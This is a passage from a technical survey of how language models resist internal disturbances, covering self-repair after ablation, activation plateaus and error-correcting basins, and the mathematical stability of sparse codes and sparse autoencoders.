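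Some of these huge values act like constants. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), setting them to zero ruined the models, but setting them to their averages did no harm. Ji and colleagues, however, found that replacing their critical neurons' activations with averages was as destructive as zeroing them. One possible reason is that massive activations occur only at certain tokens. Fixing their values at those tokens preserves that pattern, but giving a neuron the same value at every generated token erases it.

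Replacing a neuron's activation with zero can be particularly harmful. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by various factors. Halving them raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, and reversing their signs raised it to 26, but zeroing them raised it to nearly four million. The size of these activations seems to matter more than their sign, which would make sense if they mainly affect the number by which normalisation divides the vector.

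Arbitrary values are dangerous in almost any neuron, as Fep predicts. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) took 24 randomly chosen neurons in each of six language models and drove them, one at a time, to larger and larger values until the text became repetitive. A formula based on the weights and a single run of the model predicted roughly how large a value this would take. Collapse typically came at 1.4 to 1.7 times the predicted value in five of the models and at 0.3 times in the sixth, Gemma-3. A model's tolerance of silent neurons is therefore weak evidence that it can tolerate neurons stuck at a high value.

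## How later layers correct disturbances

Duplicated units let a network keep working when some are removed, without any change in how the remaining units behave. Later layers can also protect the output by changing their behavior.

When an experimenter alters a hidden activation and the output barely changes, there are three possible reasons. Later layers may not use the altered direction, another component may compensate for what was lost, or later layers may push the activation back towards its original value.

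### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a component writes a number s to the residual stream. Normally s is 1, and so is the output. In network A, the output does not depend on s. In network B, the output is s plus the contribution of a backup unit, max(0, 1 − s). In network C, the output is s plus a correction, −0.9(s − 1).

| Network | Output at s = 0 | Output at s = 2 | Output at s = 0 with later units frozen |
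|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing reads s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: a backup takes over | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C: a later layer pushes back | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |

Ablating the component (s = 0) hardly changes any network's output, so it cannot tell the networks apart. Freezing the later units at their values from the undisturbed run shows that A is the only network that does not rely on their response. Doubling s then separates B from C, because the backup does not respond to an excess, while the correction removes most of it.

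### Self-repair after an ablation

In **self-repair**, later components make up for an ablated one. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 Small, where "backup" attention heads became more active after researchers removed the heads that normally copied a name.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this correction in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, and replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the top token when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the outputs of later layers can change too.

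In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention layer at depth 18 made the one at depth 20 contribute more to the top token's score. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less after an ablation.

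In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the lost direct effect explained 92% of its variance, though this does not mean that 92% of the loss was restored. The model was trained without dropout, which disables random units during training, so dropout does not explain the compensation.

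Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single attention heads and ordinary text. Their main measurements cover a million tokens in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

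Many heads showed some repair on average, but it was rarely complete. The amount of repair also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, from almost none to enough to push the score higher than it was before the ablation.

Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from any backup component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head increases the scaling by 2%. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so more than half of the 0.5 loss seems to have been repaired. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

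Another part of the correction comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the pair contributes 0.3. Ablating the head also removes this subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of it, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

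Self-repair occurs in models that make predictions from tables as well as in language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that skipping a layer in these tabular models often lowered performance immediately, but later layers then restored it. In the TabPFN model, performance usually did not recover when the skipped layer was an early one.

### Counterweights that are always active

An ablation gives only one point on the curve relating a disturbance to the response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured several points. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons with a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 the value from a matching statement with the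 opposite answer, and at λ = 0 the midpoint of the two.

On this scale, setting a neuron to zero can be a large intervention. If its activation is 4 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, the neutral value is 3. Zero then corresponds to λ = −3, far beyond the opposite answer's value of λ = −1. Standard ablations therefore differ in strength from prompt to prompt, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

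For a later neuron or direction r, the contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

When γ is negative, r opposes the core, and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Of 81 candidate directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

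A reliable slope shows that a direction responds, but not that the response is linear. The evidence for linearity is that a straight line predicted the responses at held-out intermediate doses to within 9% of the response range for the median direction. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. None of the doses strengthened the signal, so the experiment cannot exclude units that, like network B's backup, respond when the signal is weakened but not when it is strengthened. Many of the directions already oppose the verdict in the intact model, which favours the counterweight explanation.

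Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is always a fixed response that ablation merely exposes. That conclusion is too broad, because their evidence comes from one task and a set of directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. Their experiment does show that apparent compensation can occur without anything switching on.

### Neighbouring layers

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote something in the missing direction. The same graded response can therefore produce both correction,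 when a contribution is too large, and backup, when it is missing.

The layer's Jacobian shows which directions it corrects. If a small change v enters the layer and the layer adds μv in response, the change that leaves is (1 + μ)v, because the residual stream also carries v forward. A value of μ = −1 erases the change, 0 preserves it, and a positive value amplifies it. Patrawala and colleagues calculated these values, using a symmetrised Jacobian, for the 50 directions most prominent in the previous layer's contribution. The values clustered near −1 and 0.5 where neighbouring layers opposed each other, and near 0 elsewhere.

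A layer may respond to a direction v even when the value for v is near 0, because symmetrising the Jacobian hides responses at right angles to v. To find out whether it does, one has to check whether the output changes.

This correction also happens when nothing has been disturbed. The researchers suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, which still shows self-repair, so correction by the next layer cannot fully explain it.

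### Recovery from corrupted inputs

These experiments all disturb the network's internals. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, instead disturbed the input and tracked the effect through the hidden layers. They trained a ten-layer transformer, with attention but no feed-forward layers, to continue sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they corrupted some of the numbers, the model often still predicted the correct next one, although it had been trained only on clean sequences.

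Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one position at a time, showed where the corruption mattered. In the first layer, this changed the correct answer's score about 20 times as much at corrupted positions as at clean ones. That is largely inevitable, because the activations at clean positions have barely begun to differ between the two runs. By the fourth or fifth layer, the pattern had reversed, and restoring the corrupted positions had almost no effect. This doesn't show that their activations had recovered, because the later layers may have stopped using them.

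At the final position, where the network makes its prediction, the cosine similarity between the corrupted and clean representations stayed at about 0.95 throughout the network when the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, it fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Because the representation never moved far from its clean state in the correct cases, they look more like protection from the damage than recovery from it.

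Disabling some or all of the heads in one layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so the repair did not depend on a single specialised layer. Accuracy originally fell to 50% at a corruption rate of 40%. After further training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, it did not fall to 50% until the rate reached 90%, and accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed.

The results were less clear in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Under mild corruption, such as misspellings, representations often stayed close to their clean versions whether or not the answer was correct. But a linear classifier using only the first layer's activations predicted failure moderately well, ranking a random failure above a random success 78% of the time. The information that separates success from failure may therefore lie in a few directions that barely affect overall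 cosine similarity.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

An **activation plateau** is a region around a natural activation (one that real text produces) where changes barely affect later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described plateaus in GPT-2 in *Interim research report* and proposed error correction as the explanation. Researchers usually observe a plateau by moving gradually from one natural activation to another. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) explain in *Activation plateaus* that later layers may change little for most of the way, except for a sudden jump somewhere in the middle.

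In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, then measured how far the residual stream moved after the last layer. As the mixture shifted from one prompt to the other, the curve of this distance for dissimilar prompts was flat, then steep, then flat again. The researchers call the flat areas **stable regions**.

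Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. In untrained models, the curve was almost straight. Stable regions seem to be much larger than the regions where a network is linear or nearly linear. A path between two prompts typically crossed one visible boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign.

A single global Lipschitz constant does not capture this structure. Let t be the fraction of the way from one natural activation to another, and suppose that the output goes from 0 to 1. One network's output might equal t throughout, while another's might stay at 0 until t = 0.45, climb to 1 by t = 0.55 and stay there. A disturbance of 0.1 at either end changes the first output by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. But the Lipschitz constant is 1 for the first function and 10 for the second, so ranking the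 networks by this constant would wrongly rate the second as less stable at these activations.

If the output has to cover the whole gap within a tenth of the distance, its slope must reach at least 10 somewhere. A local Lipschitz constant distinguishes the two functions, because the second function's constant is zero within 0.45 of either natural activation.

Plateaus alone do not show that a network corrects errors, because many slightly different texts call for the same continuation, and any well-trained model should therefore be fairly insensitive to small variations around natural activations. Comparing natural activations with synthetic ones that resemble them only statistically is more informative. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found flatter plateaus around real activations than around random ones with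 the same mean and covariance. Activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder directions also had less pronounced plateaus than real ones.

### Feature-specific error correction

Superposition gives a more specific reason to expect correction. A network that computes with overlapping features has to suppress the interference between them without suppressing the features themselves. It should therefore respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread across several features.

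*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction. Its main experiments altered the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the residual stream moved at layer 40, the second-to-last layer. They used 30 short web texts and took the median response.

To keep the activation's length constant, they rotated it. If a is the activation and u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, a rotation by α gives

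a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u.

Rotating the activation by 30 degrees moves it by about half its length. The **plateau-breaking angle** is the smallest angle at which the response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the researchers set this threshold at half the maximum response along the less responsive direction.

They then rotated the activation towards mixtures of the two directions, cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, after making u₁ and u₂ perpendicular. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions and α is the angle for a mixture, the model they fitted is

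(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This curve is a superellipse. When p = 2, it is an ordinary ellipse, and mixtures break the plateau as easily as pure directions do, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. When p is larger, the curve bulges outwards, so mixtures need a larger rotation to break the plateau. As p approaches infinity, the curve approaches a rectangle, and the plateau breaks only when the change along one of the two directions reaches that direction's threshold.

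| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| From a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| From a search for directions with large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Average differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
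| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive directions covered 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. Their exponent p stayed above 2 in all six models tested, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also stayed above 2 when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts or the measure of response. As they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

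The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a sin α 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction does. At p = 2.3, the mixture needs a sin α only 5% larger. This difference approaches a maximum of 41% as p approaches infinity.

The researchers also measured p in a toy network whose features they knew. The network removes noise from inputs in which two features are active, and it has 1,024 neurons for 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. For the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. For test directions with a cosine of only about 0.8 with the true ones, it was between 2.3 and 2.6. The exponents in language models might therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the real features, but this is still a conjecture, since the toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function.

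### What an exponent above 2 establishes

The argument for p > 2 starts from the fact that, with squares, the response cannot be stronger for each of two perpendicular features than for their mixtures. Suppose the response depends on w₁x² + w₂y², where x and y are the changes along each feature. If both weights are 1, every change of length 1 has the same effect. If the weights are 4 and 1, an even mixture of length 1 gives 2.5, which is more than the 1 that the second feature gives alone. With fourth powers and both weights equal to 1, a pure feature gives 1 and an even mixture gives 0.5.

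Superposition makes the limitation worse. A sum of squares in an n-dimensional space has at most n independent directions of sensitivity, no matter how many features go into it, so it cannot single out many more features than there are dimensions.

An exponent p above 2 shows that the model is more sensitive to the tested directions than to mixtures of them, but those directions may not be the model's features. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They consider p > 2 necessary but not sufficient for directions to be features.

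They also discuss explanations that do not involve correcting individual features. For example, natural activations may lie near a curved surface, and later layers may return nearby points to it. The exponent also cannot be used to tell whether later layers cancel a small disturbance or just fail to respond to it, which is the difference between networks C and A. To find out, researchers would have to follow the disturbance from layer to layer.

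### Error-correcting basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space between natural activations in more detail. They took circles of activations with the same length, each passing through a given activation, ran every point through several layers and measured how fast the result moved as the angle changed. They call a region where it moved slowly a basin. The layers spread nearby activations apart less there than elsewhere on the circle.

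On circles through two natural activations, each activation tended to lie in its own basin of low speed, with a barrier of high speed between them. Pairs of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from synthetic pairs almost perfectly in three models, but the difference appeared only over several layers.

A basin in this sense does not necessarily attract activations, because low speed only means that they spread less there than in nearby regions. The evidence for attraction comes from following synthetic activations through the network. At many layers, synthetic activations decreased in length while natural ones increased. After more layers, the growth of the synthetic activations came to resemble that of natural ones, which the researchers interpret as movement towards more natural regions. This evidence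 is suggestive but not conclusive, because very different activations can grow at the same rate.

The basins help to predict behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding a vector to its activations. They compared the best fixed strength for this vector with a strength chosen separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. Choosing the strength per token raised the share of predicted tokens that were Chinese from 74.8% to 77.9% on web text, but only from 68.1% to 69.1% on Wikipedia, which they had used to tune the fixed strength.

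A basin can also preserve an error, because later layers can return an activation to a natural state that isn't the correct one. In one example, the researchers moved the activation at the first token of a reply into the basin associated with refusals. The model then refused to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations at later tokens stayed in the refusal basin.

### Insensitive to a change or unchanged

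Most of these experiments replace a hidden representation h(x) with h(x) + v and find that the readout gives nearly the same output. They do not show that the representation is stable, because the experimenter changes it directly and does not measure how far h(x) moves when x changes.

A wide plateau allows larger changes in a hidden layer's activation with little effect on the output. For example, rotating an activation by 20 degrees moves it by 35% of its length. If the activation stays on the plateau, the output hardly changes, but a decoder with fixed weights at the disturbed layer may give a very different result.

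If later layers correct the disturbance, their own representations may be stable. Testing this requires comparing the disturbed and undisturbed runs at each of those layers and dividing the distance between their activations by the typical activation length there. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so even an uncorrected disturbance will shrink relative to the activations. Freezing the later layers' outputs at their values from the undisturbed run shows how much of this decline comes from growth alone.

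## When a sparse code is a stable function of its input

A hidden representation is usually dense, with most of its units active, so researchers often rewrite it as a sparse code that is easier to interpret. If a tiny change in the dense vector switches entries of the code on or off, any interpretation based on those entries is fragile, even if the code still describes the vector accurately.

Classical **sparse coding** describes a vector x using a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are called **atoms**. Each atom dᵢ normally has length 1. A code h lists how much of each atom to use, so Dh is the reconstruction of x. The code for x is the h that minimises

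½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Statisticians call this problem the LASSO. A larger λ sets more entries to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the others. With a single atom d, for example, the entry is dᵀx − λ when dᵀx is above λ, and zero when dᵀx lies between −λ and λ. The vector x may be an image or a network's hidden representation. Either way, it is the input to the code.

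The residual, r = x − Dh(x), is the part of x that the code leaves out. At the minimum, dᵢᵀr equals λ for every active atom whose entry is positive and −λ for every active atom whose entry is negative. For every inactive atom, it lies between −λ and λ.

### The reconstruction never moves further than the input

Let C be the set of all vectors u for which |dᵢᵀu| ≤ λ for every atom. This set is convex and contains r. In fact, r is the point of C closest to x. To see why, take any other u in C. Since x − r = Dh,

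(x − r)ᵀ(u − r) = Σ hᵢdᵢᵀu − λ Σ |hᵢ| ≤ 0.

The angle at r between the directions to u and x is therefore never acute, so u cannot be closer to x than r is.

Moving to the closest point of a convex set never increases distances. More precisely, if x changes by Δx and r by Δr, then ‖Δr‖² ≤ ΔrᵀΔx. The reconstruction changes by Δx − Δr, and expanding the square gives

‖change in Dh‖² + ‖Δr‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖².

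The reconstruction and the residual are therefore 1-Lipschitz functions of the input, for every dictionary and every λ. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) proves this for the reconstruction by comparing the optimality conditions at two inputs.

The code itself has no such guarantee. The dictionary D maps the code to the reconstruction, so the code can move much further than x in any direction that D shrinks. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (Mehta and Gray, 2012) encounters this difference in studying how well sparse coding generalises to new data. Bounding the reconstruction error on new data did not require a stable code, but the paper's bound on the error of a classifier that uses the code did.

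### Two atoms that point almost the same way

Take two atoms in the plane, d₁ = (0.9975, 0.0707) and d₂ = (0.9975, −0.0707). Their inner product is 0.99. With λ = 0.1, a few inputs have these codes:

| Input | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (2.095, −0.141) | (0, 2) | (1.995, −0.141) |
| (2.095, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.995, 0) |
| (2.095, 0.1) | (1.71, 0.29) | (1.995, 0.1) |
| (2.095, 0.141) | (2, 0) | (1.995, 0.141) |
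| (2.095, 0.3) | (2.01, 0) | (2.006, 0.142) |

Between the second and third rows, the input moves by 0.1 and the code by 1.0, ten times as far. Between the first and fourth rows, the input moves by 0.28, about 13% of its length, but the code switches entirely from one atom to the other. The reconstruction moves only as far as the input. If each atom stood for a different feature, one feature would seem to vanish and another to appear. After the second atom has switched off, the code changes very little as the input moves further in this direction.

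The factor of ten comes from the singular values of D. As long as the set A of active atoms and the signs of their entries stay the same, the active part of the code is

h_A = (D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹(D_Aᵀx − λs),

where D_A contains the active atoms and s their signs. The code then moves at most 1/σ times as far as the input, where σ is the smallest singular value of D_A. For two atoms with inner product c between 0 and 1, σ = √(1 − c). This is 0.1 when c = 0.99 and 0.71 when c = 0.5, so the code can move 10 times as far in one case and only 1.4 times in the other. When many atoms are active, σ can be close to zero even if no two of them are very similar.

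### The encoder gap

The formula for h_A applies only while the active set stays the same, so a guarantee also requires a limit on which atoms can become active. An atom's slack, λ − |dᵢᵀr|, is zero if the atom is active and otherwise measures how far it is from becoming active. Mehta and Gray introduced a margin based on this slack, which Sulam and colleagues call the **encoder gap**. For a chosen number s, the gap τ is the (s + 1)th smallest slack, so all but s of the atoms have a slack of at least τ. If exactly s atoms are active, τ is the slack of the inactive atom closest to becoming active.

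Sulam and colleagues reason that when the input changes by a vector of length at most ν, its reconstruction also moves by at most ν, so the residual moves by at most 2ν. Since the atoms have length 1, no slack can fall by more than 2ν, and a gap above 2ν therefore keeps all but s atoms switched off. The projection argument gives a tighter bound of ν on the residual's movement, so a gap above ν is enough.

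The codes before and after the disturbance then use the same s atoms. If σ_s is the smallest singular value of any set of s atoms in the dictionary, the code changes by at most ν/σ_s.

The gap ensures that inactive atoms stay inactive, but active atoms can still become inactive. If exactly s atoms are active, the active set is guaranteed to stay the same only if every active entry is also larger than ν/σ_s, so that none can reach zero.

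Similar atoms make the gap small. In the last row of the table above, the second atom has a slack of only 0.022, because its inner product with the residual is almost the same as that of the active first atom. The guarantee therefore covers disturbances of up to 0.022, although the second atom switches on only at about 0.16. A larger s increases the gap by skipping the atoms closest to switching on, but it also lowers σ_s, which must then hold for larger sets of atoms. Mehta and Gray report that on real data, setting s slightly above the number of active atoms was enough to give a useful gap.

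Their own theorems cover changes to the dictionary rather than the input, which corresponds to changing the weights of a decoder. The more general theorem allows a change in D with an operator norm of at most τ²λ/43. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, this limit is only about 0.00005. A stricter theorem also requires every active entry to be well above zero. It then guarantees that the active set stays the same, and the permitted change shrinks in proportion to τ rather than τ².

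### A certificate for a classifier that uses the code

Sulam and colleagues place a linear classifier on top of the code. Let m be the classification margin, and let w be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. If the code moves by at most ν/σ_s, the difference between two class scores changes by at most wν/σ_s. The predicted class is therefore certain to stay the same for disturbances to the input of length up to

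min(τ/2, mσ_s/w).

With a gap of 0.1, a margin of 0.5, w = 2 and σ_s = 0.8, the two limits are 0.05 and 0.2, so the certified radius is 0.05. The improved condition on the gap would double the radius to 0.1. Unlike a Lipschitz bound on the scores alone, this certificate also limits how far the hidden code can move.

Computing σ_s exactly is intractable for a large dictionary, but the similarities between atoms give a lower bound. The **coherence** μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, and σ_s² is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ. For a synthetic dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.054, this bound is positive for up to 19 atoms. With a coherence of 0.99, it is positive for at most two. Sulam and colleagues use a tighter bound based on the sum of an atom's similarities to several others.

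They measured positive encoder gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with learned dictionaries, and the gap grew as they increased λ or s. For MNIST, they trained two classifiers with 256 atoms, using λ = 0.2 for the first and λ = 0.3 for the second, and penalised similarity between atoms during training. On 200 test images, certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, and computing it required no random sampling. The gap can never exceed λ, so the certified radius was at most 0.1 for the first classifier and 0.15 for the second. Raising λ allows larger certified radii but leaves less information in the code.

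The certificate holds only for the exact minimiser, so the researchers used an iterative method to find the active atoms and then solved for their entries exactly. A sparse autoencoder normally computes its code in a single pass without solving the minimisation problem, so the certificate does not apply to it.

### Adding a squared penalty

The elastic net, a standard variant of the LASSO, adds λ₂‖h‖² to the objective. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses this penalty to bound how far the code can move when the input changes, for any dictionary.

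Suppose that two inputs differ by Δx and their codes by Δh. At each minimum, the gradient of the smooth terms balances the contribution of the ℓ₁ penalty. Subtract one balance equation from the other and take the inner product with Δh. Because the ℓ₁ penalty is convex, its contribution is never negative, so dropping it leaves

‖DΔh‖² + 2λ₂‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖ · ‖DΔh‖.

Moving the first term to the right gives 2λ₂‖Δh‖² ≤ a(‖Δx‖ − a), where a = ‖DΔh‖. The right-hand side is largest when a is half of ‖Δx‖, so

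‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖²/(8λ₂).

The code's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/√(8λ₂). This bound gives no guarantee when λ₂ = 0, but the reconstruction is still 1-Lipschitz by the preceding inequality.

The next table shows the effect of the penalty on the pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.99. The last column shows how much the penalty shrinks the entry of an atom that is active on its own.

| λ₂ | Bound for any dictionary | Actual constant for the pair | Extra shrinkage |
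|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 35 | 9.8 | 0.02% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.125 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

The bound is exact for this pair at λ₂ = 0.005. With λ₂ = 0.0001, the value Chaudhry and colleagues used for their largest model, the penalty hardly affects the pair. It would halve the constant only for two atoms with an inner product of about 0.9998, or for larger sets of atoms with an equally small singular value.

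The penalty also makes codes denser, because splitting an amount between two similar atoms gives a smaller sum of squares than assigning it all to one. In the two-atom example, both atoms are active when the input's second coordinate is between −0.14 and 0.14. Setting λ₂ = 0.005 doubles this range, to −0.28 to 0.28. If λ₂ is very large compared with λ, the code loses most of its sparsity and becomes hard to interpret.

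### The ordinary code is continuous when it is unique

Chaudhry and colleagues also describe the ordinary ℓ₁ code as a discontinuous function of the input. They argue that some of a sparse autoencoder's features stop activating altogether because its simple encoder cannot reproduce the jumps.

For a fixed dictionary, if every input x has a unique code h(x), then the code is a continuous function of the input. Suppose a sequence of inputs approaches x. Their codes stay bounded, because each code's objective value is no higher than that of the all-zero code. The limit of any convergent subsequence of these codes minimises the objective at x, because the objective is continuous. h(x) is the only minimiser, so the codes converge to h(x).

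The formula for h_A shows that the code is also affine wherever the active set and the signs stay the same. There are finitely many such pieces, and a straight line between two inputs crosses each at most once. The code is therefore Lipschitz, with a constant of at most 1/σ, where σ is the value for the worst active set that occurs. When an atom becomes active, its coefficient starts from zero, as the second atom's does in the earlier table.

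According to the paper's analysis, the stability of the ℓ₁ code depends on 1/σ, which diverges as the atoms become more similar. This is correct, but the divergence occurs across a sequence of increasingly coherent dictionaries, each of which can still have a continuous code. A slope of 1,000 may be as much of a problem for a simple encoder as a jump, so the argument about training could still hold if "discontinuous" were replaced with "steep".

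Real jumps can occur when the code is not unique. If two atoms are identical, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are equally good codes, and a solver might return (2, 0) for one input and (0, 2) for an almost identical one, though the reconstruction would not jump. Such ties are rare, because atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution give unique codes with probability 1. Hard selection rules can also cause jumps, as in TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, which discard activations outside the top K and below a threshold, respectively.

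### Coherence in trained sparse autoencoders

Chaudhry and colleagues propose elastic-net autoencoders, which combine the squared penalty with an ℓ₁ penalty whose strength differs between features. They first compared these with TopK autoencoders on synthetic data containing 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 atoms active at a time. Both methods worked well when the atoms were independent. When the atoms shared a strong common component, so that their typical inner product was about 0.9, 97.7% of the TopK autoencoder's features were dead, compared with 40.9% for the elastic-net autoencoder. A feature counted as dead if it never activated over a long stretch of training.

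They then trained both kinds on the residual streams of two language models, with 4,096 features for Pythia 70M and 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Model and approximate number of active features | Method | Dead features | Explained variance | Coherence, 90th percentile | Coherence, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
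| Pythia 70M, 16 | TopK | 2.3% | 0.680 | 0.326 | 0.986 |
| | Elastic net | 6.6% | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.936 |
| Pythia 70M, 32 | TopK | 13.9% | 0.760 | 0.329 | 0.989 |
| | Elastic net | 1.3% | 0.719 | 0.628 | 0.963 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | TopK | 88.0% | 0.505 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| | Elastic net | 55.4% | 0.199 | 0.143 | 0.585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | TopK | 80.3% | 0.656 | 0.438 | 1.000 |
| | Elastic net | 39.3% | 0.469 | 0.218 | 0.989 |

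The elastic-net version had fewer dead features in three of the four comparisons, but it always reconstructed the activations less accurately. The dead-feature comparison is biased in its favour, because the researchers trained the TopK autoencoders without the auxiliary loss that usually prevents dead features.

The maximum coherence shows how unstable an exact ℓ₁ code could be with these dictionaries. In the Pythia dictionaries with 32 active features, if the two most similar features were active together, the code could move at least 9.5 times as far as the input for TopK and 5.2 times as far for the elastic net. The TopK dictionaries for Llama contain pairs of features whose coherence rounds to 1.000, which would allow a factor of at least 45.

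The 90th percentile is harder to interpret. The elastic net raised it on Pythia and lowered it on Llama, and the paper marks higher values as better in one case and lower values in the other.

The drawbacks of the squared penalty also appear in the results. A plain elastic net on Pythia had more than 200 active features per input. At about 128 active features, the elastic net with adjustable penalties preserved 88% of the activations' overall magnitude, while TopK preserved 95%.

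It is unclear why fewer features die. The paper's explanation is that frequently active features receive a stronger penalty, which leaves room for others, but its formula gives those features a weaker penalty.

None of these experiments perturbs an input and measures how far the code moves. The elastic-net bound applies to the exact minimiser, so it does not cover the trained autoencoder, which computes ReLU(Wx + b). The Lipschitz constant of that function is at most the operator norm of W, with or without a squared penalty. Training with the penalty may produce a more stable encoder, but showing this would require measuring the encoder itself.

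### Sparse projections as a defence

Sparsity in the weights can make a classifier's output less sensitive, even when the representation is dense. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) reduces each image x to a short vector Wx before classifying it. It compares ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), in which each row of W generally uses every pixel, with a sparse version in which each row uses only a few.

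A two-class linear classifier with weights u applied to this vector has the score uᵀWx plus a constant. If the score is a distance m from zero, the prediction stays the same under any change to the image with Euclidean length below m/‖Wᵀu‖. If we instead limit how much each pixel can change, the bound is m/‖Wᵀu‖₁ per pixel.

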